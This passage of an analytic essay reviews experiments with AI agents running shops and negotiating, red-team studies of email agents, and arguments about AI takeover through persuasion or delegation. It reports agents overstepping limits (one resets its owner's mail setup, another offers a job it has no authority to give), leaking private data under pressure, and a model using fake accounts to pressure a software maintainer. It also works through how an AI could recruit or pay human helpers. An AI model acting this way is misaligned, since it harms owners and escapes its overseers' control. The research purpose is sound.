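The rest is informal. The claims handler may have the authority to approve small claims but in practice check every one with a colleague. The surveyor may accept photographs from landlords he knows. Employees learn these practices from each other and rarely write them down, and the practices change whenever somebody leaves.

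A model may lack even facts that are obvious to anyone in the building. Andon Labs, a company that puts language models in charge of small businesses, opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The order would have been sensible for most cafés, so the mistake came from missing information about this kitchen rather than poor general knowledge, and the staff supplied that information only after the eggs had arrived.

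### Applying a written policy to a customer

Customer service is convenient for testing whether a model can act on written rules, because researchers can give it the whole policy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test of this kind, τ-bench. An agent, a language model that can take actions through software, receives a company's policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with only one correct outcome under the policy (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

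GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent. Yao and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task:

pass^*k* = the average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a given task in one attempt. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will succeed in all eight attempts at a task about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). GPT-4o scored below 25% for eight attempts at the retail tasks. Consistency matters to a shop because it receives the same request many times and wants to treat customers alike.

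A successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks that come closer to testing influence. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, such as changing a setting on the phone, so the agent has to get the customer to take them. Models have improved quickly on these tasks. According to Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.1 completed about 72% of them in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 98% that November. However, the simulated customer wants the phone to work and has no reason to resist, which makes this an easier case than the roofer would be.

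High scores also depend on what the test counts as correct. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits in which small ambiguities in a policy changed whether an agent passed. In an airline task that Anthropic described when it released Opus 4.5, a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids this, so the expected response is a refusal. Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed the customer to upgrade to a better cabin and then change the flight. The test marked this solution as a failure. A real airline might see it as good service or as a loophole, and an experienced employee would know which, but it isn't clear from the written policy.

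Customers can also try to talk the agent out of applying the rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts an agent as failing if it makes an unauthorised exception after an emotional appeal, believes a false claim of authority without checking it, or bends a rule because the customer threatens to complain. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes this pressure in 132 customer-service cases, in which simulated customers differ in how they talk, what they ask for and how they react to a refusal. It gives one score for reaching the right decision and another for handling the whole case properly. Separate scores are useful because an agent can correctly refuse a refund but forget to verify who was asking.

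### Colleagues in a simulated company

An employee also has to get information and cooperation from colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests this in a simulated software firm with internal websites, documents and a chat system. Language models play the other employees, and agents get partial credit for unfinished tasks (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025). The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own. This score is old, and current models would very probably do much better.

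The agent's failures with colleagues are more instructive than its score. In one task, the agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, and he recommended a woman on another team. The agent never wrote to her but treated the task as finished.

In another task, the agent needed information from a particular colleague but couldn't find him on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to his. The renamed user was no more likely to know the answer than before. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, because people who have worked in an office know that you look for a colleague for what he knows or can approve.

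### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with real customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to make Claudius misbehave.

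Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods.

One employee asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It had acknowledged the problem and stated the right policy, but it didn't keep to that policy when more customers wanted a discount.

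Claudius did better in the second phase, described in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as looking up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Claudius also got software for keeping track of customers and could always see what it had paid for an item.

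It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions during the same period, and the customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it denied, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

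Both models could still overlook written rules that are easy to find. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that an American law from 1958 bans trade in onion futures. The law is a favourite piece of legal trivia, and the models may well have been able to describe it if someone had asked. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

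Claudius also made mistakes about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the AI boss, an employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

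Anthropic suspects that the models behaved like a friend who wants to be nice because their developers had trained them to be helpful. If so, Claudius gave discounts because it understood what its customers wanted and went along with it, not because it misunderstood them. That would also explain why better instructions and fixed procedures helped, since they gave it something to weigh against the customer's wishes.

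### A manager that did not apply its own rule

A larger shop shows in more detail how a model can state a rule and then not act on it. In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease in San Francisco, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired people, whom Andon Labs formally employed. One of them arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the logs, which show what happened:

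| Event | Luna's response |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether the shop has basic workplace rules | Writes a handbook in which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days can lead to a written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal |
| The employee starts arriving late almost every day, once by 68 minutes when working alone | Excuses each incident |
| The employee expects to arrive at 10:45 and clocks in at 11:08 | Has already replied that 10:45 is no problem, since the first hour is quiet |
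| Andon Labs tells Luna to search its memory for the handbook | Finds it and proposes a documented verbal warning |
| Andon Labs adds that formal conversations with the employee have already taken place | Recommends parting ways |

The second and third rows show the failure. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays reporting by *Time*, attributes it partly to the handbook dropping out of Luna's limited working memory. But Luna hardly needed a handbook to know that a manager should speak to someone who is late this often. Its reply about 10:45 would have been considerate if the employee had been late once. Luna apparently handled each late arrival separately and didn't notice the pattern.

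Luna did not act on a problem that built up over weeks, but it did respond to a single clear breach. When the same employee left the shop empty in the middle of a shift, Luna told the employee to come back at once and recorded the incident.

The last row is weak evidence that Luna could manage staff once it had the facts. According to Mint's account of the *Time* report, an Andon Labs staff member asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, conceded that the question was leading. Accounts of the earlier months also differ. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had been giving warnings and arranging extra training for months, but in the logs Luna believed no formal step was on file. Both accounts could be true if Luna had lost track of the warnings as well as the rule.

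The model was recent. Andon Labs identifies it as Claude Opus 4.8 in a post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), and adds that most models would have done the same. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and *Time* attributed the loss partly to lenient management. But new shops often lose money, and there was no human manager with the same budget for comparison.

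Some of these problems are easy to fix. Andon Labs could show Luna the handbook and the attendance record before each reply to an employee, much as Anthropic made Claudius check costs before quoting a price. But somebody has to know in advance which rule will matter, since a handbook on lateness wouldn't have helped with the onions.

### Who has the right to ask

An employee who gets a request has to consider who is making it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and access to the chat platform Discord, where the agents talked with both their owners and other people. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

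The clearest failure was by Jarvis, an agent that managed its owner's mailbox. The researchers had planted an email there containing the owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused when someone other than the owner asked for the number, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number. Jarvis evidently treated the number as private when asked for it directly, but didn't check whether it was in the email. Unlike in Luna's case, this failure didn't require anything to be lost from memory.

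Another agent, Ash, gave in to social pressure. A researcher who wasn't its owner accused it of breaching his privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher then said time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails, which he said would speed up his search. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Nothing he said gave him a right to read them. A human assistant might also have given in to some of this, but would probably have asked the owner first.

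Ash also took drastic action to keep a secret. Another researcher told it a fictional password and asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its owner's email setup on the machine and reported that the secret was gone. The original email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to set up the mail software again. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password.

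Recognising a suspicious request didn't always protect the owner either. An agent called Doug was asked to arrange a meeting with its owner. It became suspicious and refused, but it also gave away the owner's private email address.

Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not try to estimate how often they happen. The agents ran on early software with few restrictions on what they could do, and some attempts to manipulate them failed. A company would at least give an assistant a way to check who its boss is. But the cases show that recent models can have trouble with the basic institutional fact that the same request may be proper from one person and improper from another.

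In all these cases people were influencing the agents. There is less evidence of agents influencing people inside an organisation. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. This is evidence that models may attempt such influence, but not that they succeed.

### Tactics and talk in Diplomacy

In a negotiation, an agent can do well because it talks well or because it chooses good moves, and the result alone doesn't show which. The best-studied example is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe set before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. The game therefore seems like a good test of persuasion.

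Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it finished in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game. One part of the program predicted what the other players would do and planned Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. This design could win with mediocre messages if the planning was good enough.

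Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human playing time, and translated messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with the moves they made. A message has little persuasive effect if the recipient would have made the same move anyway. They concluded that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy, but that difficulty deceiving and persuading them limited its communication.

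Another Meta program from 2022, Diplodocus, makes this conclusion more plausible. It played a version of Diplomacy without messages and came first in a tournament with 62 people, so superhuman tactics are enough to win when nobody can talk. Cicero still needed to talk sensibly, since the other players could have ganged up on one who never replied. Cicero's language model is tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be in the same game. Comparing messages with moves would work just as well with a new model.

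### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic tested a more ordinary kind of negotiation in December 2025, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

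Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run determined who got what. In that run and one other, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic could therefore compare the two models' results for the same person and often for the same item.

Employees with Opus made about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. If the two effects add up, an item would cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same person for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

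Better conversation may explain only part of the difference. When selling a laboratory-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Opus was already $20 ahead before any buyer replied. Setting a good opening price is a useful negotiating skill, but it depends more on knowing what things are worth than on understanding the particular buyer.

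The agents' bargaining style mattered less than which model they ran on. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices or on the chance of a sale. With only 69 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

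The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to their preferences.

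The models bargained only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how well either model would bargain with a person. The market was also a friendly one among colleagues who had volunteered. An insurer using an agent would have a stronger reason to pay the landlord as little as possible, and the landlord might not be able to tell that his own agent had done badly.

The interviews limited what the agents could do for their owners. They lasted less than ten minutes and didn't always draw out much detail, and the agents couldn't ask their owners anything afterward. One employee's agent, for example, bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

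## What follows for scenarios in which an AI has expert social skill

Writers on catastrophic risk imagine conversations in which an AI gets a laboratory worker to make a dangerous sample, or a government to let it command weapons. These conversations could do far more harm than an agent buying its owner a second snowboard. These writers usually say little about how the AI became so good with people, and some of their conclusions depend on that skill much more than others.

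### How risk arguments state the assumption

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the assumption its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter with this list, explains that an AI could use social manipulation for "getting support, and encouraging desired courses of action". Bostrom describes the skill behind it as psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric. He therefore treats understanding people and influencing them as a single ability, although a language model can be good at one and poor at the other.

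A superpower in Bostrom's sense also requires much more than expert skill. The AI's ability must far exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined, and models that beat champion debaters because they write faster are nowhere near that standard.

Bostrom doesn't claim that knowing about people is enough to influence them. The reading guide mentions another route, in which an AI that is very good at AI research builds the social skills it lacks. If that is possible, poor social skills would delay such an AI but not stop it.

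*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument from a university seminar, shows that little of the argument depends on persuasion. Some premises concern the AI's goals, such as the premise that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Another premise is that a self-improving AI could bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". Persuasion is only one way to gain that control. An AI that could hack well enough, or invent powerful enough machines, might not have to convince anybody.

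Later authors' scenarios differ in how much they depend on an AI being persuasive. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as persuasion, manipulation, scientific research, strategy and engineering. A system needs to excel at only some of these, so it could meet his definition and still be bad at persuading people.

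Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, deliberately avoids assuming superhuman persuasion in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it, because the computing power needed to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. They could recruit human allies through deception and threats, but also by honestly promising to treat them well afterwards.

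Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity by means nobody can specify in advance. Similarly, someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict that they will lose without predicting the moves. The comparison is weaker for persuasion, because an AI can't practise persuasion against itself as it can chess. But their argument doesn't depend on persuasion, since an AI that found people hard to convince could pay them or find a plan that didn't involve them.

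*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the near future with two endings. In the darker one, American officials give an AI more and more authority, partly because it is a skilled adviser and lobbyist and partly because they fear falling behind China. The story doesn't separate the effects of these two causes, and the fear of falling behind could be enough on its own to make officials hand over that authority.

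In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most specific prediction of the sceptics, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that participants in many experiments lose little or nothing by being persuaded.

The fundraising experiment partly tests this prediction, since the AI raised more than professional canvassers did. But the sums were tiny, and many would say that giving to children in need isn't against the donors' interests. The borrowers in China had more at stake and resisted the AI more, but the AI callers were primitive. We therefore still don't know whether the prediction holds for the kind of act that risk scenarios involve.

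### The argument in three steps

Anyone who takes a model's high scores on tests of psychology as a sign that it could talk people into a catastrophe is relying on something like this argument:

1. An AI can learn detailed facts about people, including those whom the scenario involves.
2. These facts make it able to change what people believe and do.
3. That ability is enough to move the people whose help the scenario needs.

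None of the works above states the argument in quite this form. It is useful mainly for sorting the evidence, because most experiments bear on only one of its steps.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning facts about people | Models estimate social norms better than nearly everyone, and forecast the results of experiments fairly well | Much about a particular person or company is unwritten, and models often ask too little to find it out |
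| Turning those facts into influence | o3 did much better against the logical bot when it could see what the bot knew and wanted | Models often fail to act on what they have inferred about someone, and personal data hardly improved political persuasion |
| Moving the people the scenario needs | Models got people to sign petitions and give small sums | Borrowers paid AI callers less, few voters answered chatbots, and changed opinions mostly reverted within months |

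The contest between models and expert persuaders is missing from the table because it doesn't fit the second step well. That step combines a claim that the AI will have influence with an explanation of the influence's source. The contest is good evidence for the claim but, if anything, evidence against the explanation, because the models persuaded people with information about the issue and there is little sign that they did it by understanding the individual.

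A model's test scores therefore don't show that it can influence people, because a model can do well on questions about beliefs and then ignore those beliefs when it acts. A model with a poor grasp of other minds isn't necessarily harmless either. In MindGames, o3 persuaded about half of the people whose knowledge and wishes were hidden from it, though it almost always failed to persuade the bot.

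The source of a model's influence still matters for the third step. A persuader that relies on information about the topic needs many plausible points in favour of what it wants. Such points exist for almost any government policy, but there are few good reasons for a technician to switch off an alarm at a stranger's request. An AI would have to invent some, for instance by claiming that the alarm is faulty. In the political experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people seldom noticed the falsehoods. A technician, however, can check the claim by looking at the alarm or telephoning the supervisor.

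Knowing about the individual would probably help more in such a case than it does in politics. For example, the AI could use the fact that this technician has complained about false alarms all month and is afraid of waking the supervisor. Models are weak at finding out facts like these and at using them unprompted, so the gap between what they know about people and how they act on it may protect people more in the conversations that risk scenarios depend on than it does in politics. This is a guess, since the experiments with policies and donations don't test it.

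### Stipulations and forecasts

Some scenario writers assume for the sake of argument that an AI has expert social skill, then ask what would happen next. Tests of present models can't refute an assumption about a hypothetical system, and such assumptions are often useful. For example, a bank can ask what a dishonest cashier could steal without first showing that any of its cashiers are dishonest.

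A forecast that real AI systems will have expert social skill needs evidence about how much skill, by when and under what conditions. It is a mistake to treat a conclusion that depends on assuming the skill as a forecast. For example, if an AI could talk anyone into anything, human approval would be no obstacle to it. It doesn't follow that human approval will be no obstacle to the AI systems that companies build in the next few years.

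Bostrom's definition makes this mistake easy, because under it an AI with the superpower of social manipulation can get more human help than everyone else combined. Whether any system will ever have that superpower is a separate question. A forecast also has to distinguish that superpower from the skill of the best human experts, which is far less. Even the most gifted fraudsters and spies usually need weeks or months to recruit someone, and many people turn them down. An AI with their skill would also often fail with a particular person, but it could work on thousands of people at once, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to Bostrom's.

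Sceptics can make a similar mistake by treating a failure of present models as a limit on future ones. LLAMA-2 failed at Rock, Paper, Scissors, but within a few years frontier models could play it well. A model could probably also learn to ask questions before arguing.

Training on outcomes could narrow the gap between knowing and acting without teaching a model anything new about people. A company that runs a chatbot can record whether a conversation had any effect, which ordinary text leaves out. The reward model in the *Science* study and the sales agent Javo both learned from such records, with good results.

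This kind of training works best when results are frequent, quick and easy to record, as they are in sales. Nobody has records of thousands of conversations in which a stranger asked a laboratory worker to break a safety rule, with a note of which workers did. If developers reward a quick result, such as a change of opinion at the end of a chat, the model learns to produce that result, which may not last.

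Bostrom's AI researcher would face the same shortage of feedback when it set out to build its own social skills. It could practise on simulated people, but simulated patients were much easier to help than real ones, so it might learn habits that work only in the simulation. It could practise on real people if it already had millions of users, as a deployed chatbot does. However, it is unclear how far skill at ordinary requests, such as asking someone to buy a sofa, carries over to rare and dangerous ones. Human skill carries over to some degree, which is why a charity might hire a former salesperson, but charities don't ask donors to risk their jobs.

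### How many people have to agree

How persuasive an AI must be in a scenario depends heavily on whose agreement it needs. After talking to a model, 48% of a policy's initial opponents supported it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI could get people to help with a dangerous plan at the same rate.

Suppose the plan requires five particular officials, each of whom has to sign an order. The chance that all five agree is

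0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. Now suppose that any one of twenty technicians could do what the plan requires. The chance that at least one of them agrees is

1 − (1 − 0.48)²⁰ = 1 − 0.52²⁰ ≈ 0.999998

so the AI almost always finds someone. The table adds a committee of five that decides by majority and three other success rates. The 34% and 24% are the best and worst results among the groups of human persuaders with initial opponents, and the 1% is an invented rate for a request that carries real risk.

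| Chance that one person agrees | All of five agree | At least three of five agree | At least one of twenty agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2.5% | 46% | Over 99.99% |
| 34% | 0.5% | 22% | 99.98% |
| 24% | 0.08% | 9% | 99.6% |
| 1% | One in ten billion | 0.001% | 18% |

With five named officials, the AI is about 6 to 32 times as likely to succeed as the human persuaders, because its advantage multiplies with each person, but it still fails 39 times out of 40. With twenty interchangeable technicians, persuaders at any of the first three rates succeed almost every time, so the AI's superhuman skill adds almost nothing to the plan that persuasion suits best. For that plan, the AI would benefit more from being able to reach twenty suitable people without attracting attention.

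The same calculation, run in reverse, shows how persuasive an AI would have to be. To have an even chance of winning over all five officials, it would need an 87% success rate with each, and for a 90% chance it would need 98%. A scenario in which several named people must all cooperate therefore assumes near-perfect persuasion, even if the AI is described only as an expert.

These figures assume that each person decides independently, which colleagues rarely do. If the five officials always made the same decision, the AI would persuade all of them 48% of the time instead of 2.5%. If the twenty technicians always made the same decision, its chance of finding a helper would fall from near certainty to 48%. Real groups are somewhere in between. One official's signature may reassure the next, and a technician who finds the request odd may warn the others.

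The 48% figure is an even bigger weakness, because it describes paid volunteers changing their opinions about policies, which put nobody at risk. The share of people an AI could persuade to commit a serious breach of the rules could easily be below 1%, and nobody has measured it. At 1%, an AI would have to approach 69 people for a 50% chance of finding at least one helper, and anyone who refused could report it.

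An AI could raise its odds by picking people who already sympathise with it, or by talking to the same person for months. The people it wants to persuade could also lower those odds easily by requiring two signatures where one was enough before. The AI's chance would then fall from 48% to 23%, provided that the two people decide separately and the AI can't look for more willing ones. Keeping one signatory, but training that person to resist the AI as well as people resisted the best human persuaders, would lower it only to 34%.

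### When nobody has to be persuaded

An AI doesn't need persuasive skill to gain power that people give it for their own reasons. They may delegate because the AI is cheaper, because it works at night, or because a competitor has already done so. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, fear of losing a race to China is a major reason people hand over power.

People already delegate to AIs on a small scale without needing to be persuaded. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a lease to see what would happen. Most of the job applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. The Anthropic employees in Project Deal let their agents spend real money without checking back with them. All of these people could withdraw what they had handed over, and the sums were small, so the cases don't show that a government would put an AI in charge of weapons. But they do show that models being poor at reading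 people isn't a sufficient reason to dismiss a scenario about delegation.

The main concern in such a scenario is whether people notice when the AI serves them badly and can still take power back from it. Project Deal offers mildly discouraging evidence about noticing, since the employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

Poor social skill can make an AI more dangerous once it holds power. Jarvis gave away its owner's bank details without trying to persuade anyone. An AI that runs a power station would be dangerous for a similar reason if it couldn't tell who had the right to give it instructions.

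Paying people also requires less of an AI than persuading them. The shop staff Luna recruited only had to believe they would be paid. An AI with money could hire one person to rent a building and another to receive a parcel, and neither task would necessarily look suspicious by itself. The AI would still need a way to pay people and a believable identity, and the people it hired would have to remain unaware of the overall plan. These are serious obstacles, but experiments on changing opinions provide very little evidence about them.

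### Manipulation in companies' safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, has a threshold that closely fits the delegation scenarios. It applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that could plausibly commit sabotage with disastrous long-term results. The definition does not include the system's ability to persuade people.

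The policy has no separate threshold for persuasion. Its other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and the automation of research. The policy treats manipulation as something a model might be inclined to do. A developer should argue that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, and can support this with evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic also warns that highly capable systems might manipulate the evidence people use to judge whether those systems are safe.

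The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability, with levels from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and planned to deal with them through its rules for users and by watching for misuse.

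OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument entirely unpersuasive. He had also put it to OpenAI's o3, and its response was that the argument was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that OpenAI should restore the category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, supports dropping persuasion but still raises concerns about manipulation and deception.

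Mowshowitz's main objection is that OpenAI had considered only ordinary, reversible harms, and that *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* gives no reason to expect the threat to stay that way. A sufficiently persuasive AI might also convince other AIs, he argues. The follow-up to the debating contest supports OpenAI's position on public opinion, because most of the models' effect faded within months. It is not reassuring about single acts, because a technician who has been persuaded to switch off an alarm may change his mind too late to prevent the harm.

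Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's published commitments, largely because of the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four risks that signatories have to assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the same four risks to comply with the code and a Californian law. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework still does not include persuasion.

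Anthropic makes the same division. It assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, while its voluntary policy does not include it as a capability. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control.

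OpenAI's newer framework sets out capability tiers and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for three of its four risks, but does neither for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which leaves traces because it needs many accounts and messages. It is less clearly suited to a private conversation with one well-placed person, which may end before anyone reviews it.

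Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level for manipulation, though it too calls the level exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm is a likely result. Experiments so far show large effects on beliefs and smaller ones on behaviour, but in low-stakes contexts such as petitions, shopping and small sums of money. They therefore don't establish whether any model meets the definition.

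For a model at this level, Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against stricter protection on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. Both points hold better for mass campaigns than for recruiting a few people. For example, society can debate a false story about an election but not a message that only one technician has read.

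None of these documents clearly covers the scenario in which an AI recruits a few helpers for its own purposes. Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm others. Its level for misaligned models covers whether a model understands its situation and can get around oversight, but not whether it can win people over. OpenAI defines manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference. Its tiers for loss of control cover deception, and its definition of that risk includes extortion, but neither addresses whether a model could get an employee to help it willingly. Anthropic's policy comes closest because it calls for evidence about a model's propensity to manipulate, but a low propensity in tests is hard to rely on without knowing how much damage the model could do if it tried.

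Companies also have trouble measuring the ability. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a conversation with a model or to a baseline without AI, then record their attitudes again and give them an opportunity to act. The researchers measure how often the model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. This design can distinguish changes in people's attitudes from changes in what they do, but no ethics board would let researchers use it to test a dangerous act.

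Testing on simulated people avoids the ethical problem but is less informative. Anthropic ran such a test on a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had trained to help with any request, and the model scored in the range of the threshold for the second tier of harmful manipulation. However, the test appears to be saturated, which means that models already score close to the maximum and further differences in persuasive skill no longer show up in the scores. A high score could mean that the model is dangerous, or only that simulated people are easy to manipulate.
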